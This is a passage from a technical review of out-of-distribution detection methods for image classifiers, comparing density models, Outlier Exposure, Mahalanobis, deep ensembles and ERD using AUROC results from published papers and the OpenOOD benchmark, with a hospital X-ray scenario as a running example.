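In theory, a perfect density model ranks inputs in the same order as a classifier trained to separate ID data from uniform noise. A likelihood ratio does the same as a classifier trained to separate ID data from the altered images used to train the background model. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested both pairs with unlabelled CIFAR-10 images as ID data. None of the four detectors used real outliers, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The means below exclude uniform noise, which all four detect perfectly.

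| AUROC | Mean of 7 sets | SVHN | Classrooms | Faces | CIFAR-100 | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | 0.571 | 0.071 | 0.890 | 0.578 | 0.530 | 0.705 |
| Classifier against uniform noise | 0.459 | 0.712 | 0.347 | 0.351 | 0.473 | 0.447 |
| PixelCNN++ likelihood ratio | 0.597 | 0.126 | 0.889 | 0.583 | 0.536 | 0.745 |
| Classifier against altered images | 0.529 | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

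The density models have better mean scores and the classifiers do better on house numbers, but none of them is usable. A VAE's likelihood had a mean score of 0.580, about the same as PixelCNN++. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences on individual test sets to chance in training. The classifier trained on noise learned its task almost perfectly within a few passes through the data.

Real outliers and class labels each change the results. The next table combines these results with AUROCs from the main experiments in the same paper, averaged over the six test sets they share, again excluding uniform noise.

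| Detector | Class labels | Real outliers | Mean of 6 sets | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ likelihood | no | no | 0.548 | 0.530 |
| Classifier against uniform noise | no | no | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Classifier against OpenImages | no | yes | 0.872 | 0.586 |
| Plain classifier's confidence | yes | no | 0.910 | 0.896 |
| Outlier Exposure | yes | yes | 0.968 | 0.900 |

Training without labels, using OpenImages photographs as outliers, raises the mean score far above that of any density model but barely helps on CIFAR-100. Training with labels and no outliers reaches 0.896 there. So density models, like the binary classifiers, fail on near OOD inputs because they never learn to tell the known classes apart.

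### Training density models on outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to a PixelCNN++ model trained on CIFAR-10. They compared its loss on ID images with its loss on surrogates and penalised the model unless the surrogate's loss was higher by at least one bit per pixel. Per pixel, the added loss for a pair of images is

$$\max\{0,\; 1 + b_{\text{in}} - b_{\text{out}}\}$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per pixel that the model assigns to an image. If the ID image takes 3.5 bits and the outlier 2.4, the loss is 2.1. It reaches zero once the outlier takes 4.5. Two passes through the data were enough for the loss to settle.

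| Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.524 | 0.685 |
| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| LSUN | 0.764 | 0.909 |
| Mean of 8 sets, including noise | 0.658 | 0.837 |

Outlier training therefore corrects the ranking of house numbers, but the detector is still weak. At the threshold that detects 95% of house numbers, it also wrongly flags 86.9% of CIFAR-10 images. Its mean of 0.837 is below the 0.893 of the same paper's softmax baseline, which uses class labels but no outliers. After outlier training, the score also no longer estimates density, so the generative model has become an outlier classifier that takes a lot of compute.

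The method worked better on text. The ID data were passages from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, and the surrogates came from Wikipedia. The loss pushed the model to give every possible next word equal probability on the surrogates. For a model that predicts words, the mean AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.992, and the share of ID passages wrongly flagged when 90% of outliers were caught fell from 48.5% to 1.0%. For a model that predicts characters, the AUROC rose only from 0.775 to 0.863, and the false alarm rate was still 89.4%. Wikipedia and the Penn Treebank may differ more clearly in word choice than in spelling.

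### Density in feature space

The Mahalanobis detector works on the classifier's features instead of pixels. It assumes that the features of each class follow a single Gaussian distribution.

That assumption can fail. Suppose the features of one disease form two groups, around −5 and 5 on some axis, because half of the patients were lying down for the X-ray. If each group has a variance of 1, the class as a whole has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. A new image at 0 resembles neither group, but its squared distance is 0, the best possible score. A typical training image at 5 has a squared distance of 25/26, or about 0.96, which is worse.

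Nearest-neighbour detectors need no assumption about shape. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a common version that scores an input by the distance to its $k$-th nearest training image in feature space. This distance $r$ amounts to a density estimate. If a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions contains $k$ of the $n$ training images, the density there is roughly

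$$\frac{k}{n\,V_d\,r^d}$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In the example, the nearest neighbours of the new image are about 5 away, so the detector would flag it. The price is that the hospital must store the features of its archive and search them for every new X-ray.

The energy score is arguably also a density score. Wu and colleagues derive it from a model in which $\log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$. Because $Z$ is the same for all inputs, energy would rank them exactly as density does if this model held. But ordinary classifier training does nothing to make the model hold, because it constrains only the class probabilities, which do not determine the energy.

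Bitterwolf and colleagues compared feature density with outlier training, giving both kinds of detector access to the same surrogates. For the Mahalanobis detector, they used the surrogates to choose the size of a small perturbation to the input and the weights on different layers of the network. The figures below are mean AUROCs with OpenImages as surrogates, followed by the AUROC on the near OOD set, which is CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifier and CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 classifier.

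| Detector | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.919 | 0.896 | 0.821 | 0.761 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.916 | 0.868 | 0.859 | 0.708 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.973 | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.760 |

The Mahalanobis detector is far better than any of the pixel densities, but Outlier Exposure beats it in every column. With Tiny Images as surrogates, the mean for the CIFAR-10 classifier was 0.911 with Mahalanobis and 0.976 with Outlier Exposure. The two were nearly the same on near OOD inputs with 100 known classes. Mahalanobis accepted 81.4% of CIFAR-10 images and Outlier Exposure accepted 79.8%, both only slightly fewer than a plain classifier.

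Feature density can only detect differences that the features preserve. A classifier trained to tell known diseases apart may discard a detail that doesn't help distinguish them, and a new disease that differs only in that detail would then have features similar to those of a known disease. Networks pretrained on large, varied datasets probably discard less, so density could perform better with them than these tests suggest. The tests used networks from 2022 or earlier, trained on images of 32 × 32 pixels.

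### Where density does better

Density-based detectors have their clearest advantage when an outlier classifier is trained on badly chosen surrogates. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a shared network for CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the only surrogate outliers. Its binary output had a mean AUROC of 0.618 on six other sets, excluding uniform noise, compared with 0.654 for the PixelCNN++ likelihood, which used neither outliers nor labels. The gap was largest on classrooms, where the classifier scored 0.373 and the likelihood 0.890, although the classifier did better than the likelihood on faces and Tiny Images. Outlier Exposure with the same house numbers averaged 0.879, so a detector that includes class confidence suffers much less from poor surrogates.

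Feature density can also outperform a learned classifier when the outliers in the wild mixture differ from those that come later, as the Mahalanobis detector did against WOODS on three of five test sets. Even plain likelihood works very well when the ID data are simple and the outliers are complex. The flow trained on house numbers scored 0.987 on CIFAR-10 photographs without seeing any outliers in training. Images from an inspection camera that always photographs the same blank surface might be simple enough for this, but those in an X-ray archive are not.

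The remaining case is a team with no usable surrogates. Wu and colleagues note that medical and industrial images look very different from public photographs and that good external collections are scarce. Instead of using density, they make outliers by transforming the ID images, for example by rotating them or keeping only their outlines. They fine-tune the classifier for ten passes through the data so that these copies get higher energies than the originals. They report results similar to or better than the best existing methods on both near and far OOD inputs. However, the transformations need to be chosen with care, because a rotated X-ray of a known disease still shows that disease, and a detector trained this way may flag every patient whose image was scanned sideways.

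## Experiments against ensembles

Ordinary ensembles are trained without outliers, but they can detect near OOD inputs about as well as a classifier trained with Outlier Exposure. Țifrea and colleagues compared the two on three image datasets, holding back half the classes as outliers, and the ensemble had the higher AUROC on two of them. Their method, ERD (ensembles with regularized disagreement), trains an ensemble on wild data and beat both on all three datasets. However, ERD did no better than guessing in one of two tests on unseen chest diseases.

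### How a deep ensemble scores an input

The usual way to build an ensemble comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016). Engineers train several networks, typically five, each from a different random starting point and with the images in a different random order. This is enough to make the networks differ, because many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, made the results worse, since such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images.

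Let $p^{(j)}$ be the prediction of network $j$ out of $J$, and let $\bar p$ be the average prediction. The standard OOD score is the entropy of the average, $H(\bar p) = -\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$, which is high when the average spreads its probability over many classes. It has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac1J\sum_j H\big(p^{(j)}\big) + \frac1J\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(j)}\,\|\,\bar p\big)$$

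The left-hand sum is the uncertainty of the individual networks, and the right-hand sum is their disagreement, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each prediction from the average. In the earlier example of two networks that predict 0.9 and 0.1, the total entropy is 0.693, of which 0.368 is disagreement.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Adding networks raised the entropy of the predictions on letters, and did the same for a dog-breed classifier given photographs of other things. The ensembles also classified more accurately. On ImageNet, five networks cut the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1% and ten cut it to 18.7%, so most of the improvement came from the first five.

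### Why the members can agree on an unseen class

In the test on letters, the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a handwritten 1. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this kind of error is unavoidable for classifiers trained only on ID data. For example, a network that has learned to tell cars from trucks will confidently label a dog a truck if the dog has the features the network uses to recognise trucks.

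Training more networks on the same labels may not help, because they are likely to learn similar features. Five networks that recognise bacterial pneumonia by a cloudy patch could all give that diagnosis for a new viral pneumonia. The averaged entropy and the disagreement would then both be low.

Li and colleagues also tested Paplhám and colleagues' point that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the ID data grow. They used a three-class linear classifier on fixed features, with a Bayesian approximation instead of an ensemble, and detection got worse with more data. This setup favours the argument, because enough data can determine a linear classifier's weights and therefore its predictions everywhere. Deep networks, however, could in principle agree on all ID data and still differ elsewhere.

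Disagreement may also add little to what a single network's uncertainty already shows. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared how ensembles behave on ordinary test images and on shifted images of the same classes, such as blurred ones. The networks disagreed more on the shifted images, but when the individual networks were equally uncertain about an ordinary image and a shifted one, they disagreed nearly as much on both. Abe and colleagues also found that one larger network could match an ensemble of four smaller ones, and that the two improved on a single small network for largely the same images. None of the tests used unseen classes, so the results don't show how useful disagreement is for finding a new disease.

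### Training an ensemble to disagree

ERD uses the wild batch to create disagreement between models, which random starting points may not do. It starts from the classifier the hospital already has and makes a few copies. Each copy trains on the labelled archive together with the whole wild batch, and every image in the batch gets the same arbitrary label. One copy might train with the batch labelled "fracture" and another with it labelled "collapsed lung".

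Suppose the classifier distinguishes ten equally common diagnoses, and the batch holds 950 ordinary X-rays and 50 of the new pneumonia. The label "fracture" is right for about 95 of the ordinary X-rays and wrong for the other 855. It is also wrong for the pneumonia X-rays, but the archive has no images of this pneumonia, so a network can learn to call them fractures without making mistakes on the archive. To learn the same label for the 855 ordinary X-rays, it would have to contradict the correct labels of thousands of similar archive images.

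Neural networks tend to fit such contradictory labels late in training, so ERD stops before then. Țifrea and colleagues keep the version of each copy with the highest accuracy on held-out ID images. This accuracy falls once the network starts applying the arbitrary label to ordinary images, so the rule needs no known outliers.

The OOD score is the total variation distance between two networks' predictions, averaged over all pairs:

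$$D(x) = \frac{2}{J(J-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac12\sum_{c}\big|p^{(i)}_c(x)-p^{(j)}_c(x)\big|$$

It is high for the new pneumonia, which each network gives a different diagnosis, and low for ordinary X-rays, on which the networks agree.

### The proof and its conditions

Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a simplified case in which the data form tight clusters, the network has two layers, and only a small share of the labels in any cluster are wrong. According to an earlier theorem on label noise, gradient descent then reaches a point where the network gives every input near a cluster's centre that cluster's majority label.

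An ordinary X-ray from the batch falls in a cluster made up mostly of archive images, so the network predicts its true diagnosis. X-rays of the new pneumonia form their own clusters, where every image is labelled "fracture". The result also applies to new images near these cluster centres, so the ensemble should detect later cases of the same disease.

The theorem holds only if the share of wrong labels in a cluster is at most $\frac{1}{4(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of known classes. For five classes, the limit is 6.25%. In the test on half of CIFAR-10, each known class had about 4,000 labelled images and 500 in the wild batch, so when the arbitrary label is wrong for a class, about 11% of that class's labels are wrong. The theorem therefore does not cover this experiment, even if the images form neat clusters, and the evidence for ERD on real images is experimental.

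The stopping time also works less well for near outliers. Because these outliers resemble known classes, the networks take longer to learn the arbitrary label for them. On half of CIFAR-10, accuracy on held-out ID images began to fall before the networks had learned the label for all the new images, so the ensemble did not disagree on every outlier.

### Results with half of the classes unseen

In the main tests, outliers made up half of the wild batch, and the test outliers came from the same classes as those in the batch. ERD used three 20-layer networks, and the ordinary ensemble used five. OE took its surrogate outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images. The figures below are AUROCs, and the second column lists what each detector could use besides labelled ID data.

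| Detector | Additional information | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | none | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Outlier Exposure | surrogate outliers | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | known outliers like those in the test | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Mahalanobis, tuned on wild data | wild batch | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| nnPU | wild batch and its exact outlier fraction | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
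| Two-classifier method | wild batch, and test outliers for tuning | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Early-stopped binary classifier | wild batch | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| ERD | wild batch | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

ERD has the best result on both sets of photographs and is just behind nnPU on house numbers. It beats the ordinary ensemble partly because it also had a wild batch containing thousands of images from the outlier classes. The early-stopped binary classifier had the same batch, so ERD's lead of 0.04 to 0.15 over that classifier comes from the method.

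The ordinary ensemble does surprisingly well for a detector with no outliers at all. On CIFAR-100 only ERD beats it, and by just 0.03.

An AUROC of 0.81 still means many false alarms. To catch 95% of the outliers on CIFAR-100, ERD must also flag 59% of ordinary images, compared with 65% for the ordinary ensemble. At ERD's rates, a batch of 950 ordinary X-rays and 50 new cases would produce about 560 false alarms and 47 or 48 detections. Du and colleagues reported a higher AUROC of 0.931 for SAL on the same division of CIFAR-100, but they used a larger network and different training sets, so the gap does not show that SAL's method is better.

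The ranking is different for far OOD inputs:

| ID data, outliers | Ordinary ensemble | Outlier Exposure | Binary classifier | ERD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A binary classifier trained on the wild batch is all that these cases need.

### Why the binary classifier struggles with near outliers

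In the surrogate experiments, binary classifiers failed on near OOD inputs because their training outliers came from another source, but here the batch contained the right outliers. A more likely explanation for the CIFAR-100 result is that the binary classifier, like a density model, never learns to tell the known classes apart. It has to separate 50 varied classes from 50 others, with only about 50 wild images of each new class and an equal number of ordinary images wrongly labelled as outliers. Țifrea and colleagues suggest that such detectors produce indistinguishable features for ID inputs and outliers when the ID classes are diverse. ERD's networks can already recognise the known classes when they start, so they only have to learn what to do with the rest.

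On half of CIFAR-10, with about 500 wild images of each new class, the binary classifier beat both the ordinary ensemble and OE. Its poor result on house numbers needs a different explanation, because nnPU reached 0.96 with the same batch. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) introduced nnPU, which is designed to correct for the ordinary inputs in the batch. The exact outlier fraction evidently helped nnPU on digits but not on CIFAR-100, where nnPU barely beat guessing.

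### Two classifiers with opposite aims

ERD was not the first attempt to create disagreement with unlabeled data. Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, put two classifiers on top of one shared network. After ordinary training, they fine-tune both on labelled ID data while adding this loss on the unlabeled images:

$$\max\Big\{0,\; m - \mathbb{E}_{\text{wild}}\big[H(p^{(1)}) - H(p^{(2)})\big]\Big\}$$

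The loss pushes one classifier towards equal probabilities and the other towards a confident prediction, until the average gap in entropy reaches the margin $m = 1.2$. The detector scores each input by the sum of the absolute differences between the two classifiers' predicted probabilities. Entropy alone would miss some disagreements, since predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy as predictions of 0.1 and 0.9.

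With CIFAR-100 as ID data and shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as outliers, Yu and Aizawa reported an AUROC of 0.996, compared with 0.716 for the softmax baseline and 0.963 for an earlier ensemble by Vyas and colleagues. Each member of that ensemble treats some of the known classes as outliers, and the ensemble needed 15 passes per input. Yu and Aizawa generally used the test images as their unlabeled data, which is reasonable for a weekly review but not for a detector that has to handle later inputs.

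That result did not carry over to unseen classes of the same dataset, where the method scored between 0.69 and 0.91 even when tuned with test outliers. Țifrea and colleagues found that the two classifiers disagreed too little on the outliers. The margin may also have been too large. With five known classes, entropy cannot exceed $\log 5 \approx 1.61$. If half the batch are outliers and all of them reach the largest possible entropy gap, they contribute only 0.80 to the average. A margin of 1.2 would therefore keep pushing the classifiers to disagree on ordinary images as well. Țifrea and colleagues say they kept the default settings, so this probably applies to their tests on SVHN and CIFAR-10.

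### The score and the number of networks

ERD works poorly with the standard entropy score, which is the entropy of the networks' average prediction. Over six tests, five-network ERD ensembles had a mean AUROC of 0.94 with the disagreement score and 0.77 with the entropy score. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the AUROC was 1.00 with the disagreement score and 0.36 with the entropy score.

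One reason is that when five networks confidently predict five different classes, the entropy of their averaged prediction is at most about $\log 5$ (1.61). An ordinary image whose probability is spread evenly over ten of the 100 classes has an entropy of 2.30, so the entropy score ranks it as the more likely outlier. For ordinary ensembles, the choice of score hardly mattered (0.86 with disagreement and 0.87 with entropy), which fits Abe and colleagues' finding that disagreement adds little when the networks differ only by chance.

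ERD works almost as well with two networks as with five, with a mean AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.95 over the same kinds of test. Training the networks from scratch on the mixed data helps more than adding networks. It raised the five-network result from 0.93 to 0.96 on half of CIFAR-10 and from 0.82 to 0.85 on half of CIFAR-100, but each network needed 100 passes through the data instead of about ten.

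A network with broader pretraining can do better still. Țifrea and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, and it reached an AUROC of 0.97 on half of CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on half of CIFAR-100 without using the wild batch. Its pretraining data included the classes of both datasets. On house numbers, where pretraining gave no such advantage, its AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for ERD.

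### Medical images

Țifrea and colleagues also tested ERD on a medical benchmark with chest X-rays and photographs of retinas. ERD reached an average AUROC of 0.91, compared with the best earlier result of 0.85, although many of the rival detectors had trained on known outliers.

This average covers images from entirely different domains, corrupted images and unseen diseases. All the detectors did much worse on unseen diseases than on the full set of tests, though ERD stayed ahead on average. With five networks, ERD had an AUROC of 0.77 on unseen diseases in one X-ray collection but only 0.46 in another, the NIH chest X-rays. Training from scratch raised the NIH result only to 0.50, and the pretrained transformer reached 0.54. The new diseases may look too much like the known ones in these images.

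The conditions were also easier than a hospital's. Half of each wild batch consisted of outliers, and Țifrea and colleagues measured performance on the same batch they had used for fine-tuning. In their other tests, reusing the batch gave almost the same results as using new images, but the high share of outliers probably matters more. The evidence for ERD is therefore weakest in the hospital example that motivates it.

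### What the wild batch has to contain

ERD needs at least a few outliers in the batch, so it is unsuitable for one-off anomalies and real-time alarms. With a smaller batch of 1,000 images, half of them outliers, ERD's AUROC was 0.87 on half of CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on half of CIFAR-100, compared with 0.80 and 0.78 for the ordinary ensemble. The smaller batch therefore removed nearly all of ERD's advantage on CIFAR-100. A hospital batch with 50 outliers would have a tenth as many as this test.

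Moderate changes in the outliers after fine-tuning do little harm to ERD's performance. When Țifrea and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted the test images of the unseen classes, ERD still had average AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.83 to 0.84 on CIFAR-100. However, these classes were also in the batch, and the corruption itself may have helped distinguish them from clean ID images. A class absent from the batch, such as a disease that first appears the following month, would be a harder test.

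ERD also reacts to differences that may not matter to a hospital. When the batch contained mildly corrupted images of known classes, it separated them from clean ones with an average AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary ensemble. The version trained from scratch even separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10v2, a later collection meant to reproduce it, with an AUROC of 0.91. Under the convention that images of known classes are ID, every such flag is a false alarm, although Țifrea and colleagues count these results as successes. A new scanner could therefore cause false alarms in ERD, as it could in other detectors trained on wild data.

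### Equal computing costs

A brief literature search found no comparison from 2025 or 2026 that gives ensembles and outlier training the same amount of computation, but the tests by Țifrea and colleagues allow a rough estimate. For CIFAR, their OE network was twice as deep and twice as wide as each network in the ordinary ensemble. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the computation per layer, so the OE network needed around eight times as much computation per image as each small network. Five small networks therefore needed less computation than the OE network, yet they did better on half of CIFAR-100 and only slightly worse on half of CIFAR-10. Larger networks would not necessarily have helped the ensemble, since its AUROC on half of CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.80 when Țifrea and colleagues built it from much bigger ones.

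Recent work suggests that adding members to an ensemble helps little. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), the best five-member ensemble had an AUROC of 0.905 on CIFAR-100 outliers, and using ten members raised that only to 0.912. A single-network method that takes less compute reached 0.854. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) replaces the ordinary members with Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their weights. With ten or twenty members, this improved OOD detection but worsened predictions on in-distribution data. Neither comparison includes a detector trained on outliers.

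The time needed for outlier training depends mainly on where the outliers come from. Fine-tuning on an existing collection is fast, but generating outliers can take longer than training a small ensemble. *GOOD* (2025) reports that Dream-OOD, which creates outliers with an image generator, takes more than 16 hours in total for 100 ImageNet classes.

Ensembles also usually improve accuracy on the known classes, including on shifted images, while OE can reduce it. Li and colleagues found that OE lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10%. For a hospital with several kinds of scanner, this loss could outweigh a small gain in detection.

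Engineers can also combine the two approaches. Averaging the weights of several versions of a network, instead of their predictions, gives a single network that needs one pass per input. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) corrects one such method and tests it together with OE on CIFAR-100. With the energy score, the correction lowered the FPR95 on house numbers from 75.0% to 59.9%. It also raised the classifier's accuracy from 69.9% to 72.7%, still below the 73.9% of plain fine-tuning.

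## Standard benchmarks and audits of them

Most of the comparisons so far come from papers that introduce one of the detectors they compare. A standard benchmark runs many detectors with the same code, data and tuning rules. In the largest such comparison here, Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD results on small images. Its lead nearly disappears on a 200-class version of ImageNet, where it is worse than a plain classifier on far-OOD inputs. Audits of the benchmarks suggest that some good results come from recognising which dataset an image belongs to rather than what it shows.

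### What OpenOOD contains

The 2022 version of *OpenOOD* covered 35 methods from OOD detection and neighbouring fields. For CIFAR, it trained the same network, ResNet-18, for 100 epochs and ran each method once. Zhang and colleagues raised the number of methods to about 40 for version 1.5 and trained each one three times, except on the full ImageNet. They also maintain a public leaderboard.

| ID data | Near OOD | Far OOD | Surrogates for training |
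|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, textures, Places365 | 597 other ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, textures, Places365 | 597 other ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | the other 800 ImageNet classes |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | none |

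SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection behind ImageNet. NINCO has 5,879 images that its creators picked by hand.

Zhang and colleagues excluded the shrunken versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because the resizing left obvious traces that make detection trivial. The main tests of WOODS and SAL include shrunken LSUN images, so these traces may account for some of the two methods' near-perfect results.

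### Where the three families rank

These are AUROCs from version 1.5, with near OOD before the slash and far OOD after it:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.760 / 0.852 |
| Energy, no outliers | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.759 / 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 / 0.897 | 0.587 / 0.694 | 0.619 / 0.747 | 0.554 / 0.743 |
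| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 / 0.922 | 0.802 / 0.829 | 0.826 / 0.881 | 0.770 / 0.864 |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.848 / 0.890 | not tested |

OE performs best on near OOD wherever Zhang and colleagues tested it, beating the softmax baseline by 0.08 on CIFAR-100. In the controlled experiments, by contrast, surrogates helped a great deal with far OOD but little with near OOD.

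The likely reason is that the surrogates come from ImageNet, as does Tiny ImageNet, which makes up half of the near-OOD average for CIFAR. The surrogates and Tiny ImageNet have no classes in common, but an average of 0.883 could come from an AUROC of about 0.78 on CIFAR-10 images and 0.99 on Tiny ImageNet. If so, OE would have learned mostly to recognise ImageNet photographs.

On ImageNet-200, OE's lead over the baseline on near OOD shrinks to 0.015, which is still more than the variation between training runs. Some methods trained without outliers come close. RegMixup, which trains the classifier on blends of two images, reaches 0.841 with the ordinary softmax score. On far OOD, OE scores 0.890, below the baseline's 0.901 and well below a nearest-neighbour detector's 0.932. These results date from 2023, but in 2026 Wan and colleagues' softer outlier labels improved OE only slightly on ImageNet-200.

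Zhang and colleagues didn't test outlier training on the full ImageNet. They found it hard to collect surrogate outliers that don't overlap with the test outliers, and knew of no outlier-trained method that had succeeded at that scale. WOODS and Medix have ImageNet results, but their training outliers matched the test outliers, so those results don't show whether outlier training works there without overlap.

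Density-based detectors vary widely in performance. On near OOD for ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector is barely better than guessing, while the relative version, which subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, reaches an AUROC of 0.770. Nearest neighbours do well on CIFAR-10 (0.906 near, 0.930 far) but reach only 0.711 on near OOD for ImageNet. ASH, by contrast, reaches only 0.753 on near OOD for CIFAR-10, far below the baseline, but 0.782 on near OOD and 0.957 on far OOD for ImageNet. Training the classifier with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, raises ASH's ImageNet results to 0.822 near and 0.961 far.

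The ranking of detectors can also depend on the network. Walkowiak, Szyc and Maciejewski (2023), in *Combining Outlierness Scores and Feature Extraction Techniques*, tested detectors on several networks trained on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as outliers, the softmax score beat a Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet (0.872 to 0.820) but lost to it on a Wide ResNet (0.868 to 0.903). A team that picks a detector from a leaderboard would therefore need to test it again on its own classifier.

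### Ensembles and a contaminated comparison

The table has no row for ensembles of separately trained classifiers, so the evidence on them comes from the 2022 version:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near / far | CIFAR-100, near / far | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 0.869 / 0.896 | 0.801 / 0.776 | 77.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.665 / 0.888 | 0.514 / 0.701 | 75.8% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.906 / 0.932 | 0.827 / 0.807 | 80.5% |
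| Outlier Exposure | 0.764 / 0.752 | 0.637 / 0.710 | 51.4% |

The ensemble had the best near-OOD result on CIFAR-100. It also had the best average AUROC on four tests that split one dataset into known and unknown classes, at 0.861 compared with 0.839 for the softmax baseline. But it took about 15,400 seconds to train and test on CIFAR-100, nearly twice as long as OE.

OE's results here are not a fair test, because its surrogates were the entire Tiny ImageNet training set, which includes many images of CIFAR's classes. OE therefore trained the classifier to be unsure about images from classes it was supposed to recognise, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 51.4%. The set also contained the classes of the Tiny ImageNet test outliers, which should have made detection easier. *OpenOOD* concluded that extra data seemed unnecessary, but acknowledged that the surrogates were impure and that most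 of the methods were not tuned for them. With cleaner surrogates in version 1.5, OE's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 0.637 to 0.883.

The softmax baseline is almost the same in both versions, so their results can be roughly compared. On near OOD, OE with clean surrogates scores higher than the ensemble, by 0.948 to 0.906 for CIFAR-10 and by 0.883 to 0.827 for CIFAR-100. On far OOD for CIFAR-100, the two methods are about equal. OE's advantage on near OOD may again depend on Tiny ImageNet. The ensemble needs no outliers and improves classification, so it would be the safer choice for a team whose surrogates come from a different source than the outliers it expects.

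### What large pretrained models changed

Pretraining raised the scores on CIFAR more than any of these methods did. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) cites results from Fort and colleagues (2021) for Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. After pretraining on a large dataset and fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, such a network separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of about 0.96. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the AUROC exceeded 0.995. Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that these popular tests were saturated.

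A pretrained network may already have learned the classes that the test treats as unknown. For example, SSB-hard is drawn from ImageNet-21K, so a network pretrained on that collection has probably been trained on labelled examples of SSB-hard's classes. Pretraining can then act as outlier training on the test's own outlier classes, even if the detector's designers never chose any outliers. The same concern applies to CLIP and to DINOv2, another pretrained network that Zhang and colleagues included.

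A pretrained transformer has an advantage when the outliers are everyday objects, but this is a poor guide to how well it will detect a new disease. The one that Țifrea and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on the NIH chest X-rays.

### Testing on a third dataset

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, designed a test with three datasets to measure how well detectors handle outliers unlike those they trained on. One dataset supplies the ID data, another supplies outliers for training or for setting the threshold, and a third supplies the test outliers. For example, a detector for CIFAR-10 might train on handwritten digits as outliers and then be tested on photographs from Tiny ImageNet. They ran 308 such combinations for each method.

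A binary classifier almost perfectly separated the two datasets it was trained on. When the outliers came from a third dataset, its average accuracy fell to 68%. Half of the test inputs were in-distribution, so guessing would give 50%, and a classifier that accepted every in-distribution input would reach 68% by catching only 36% of the outliers.

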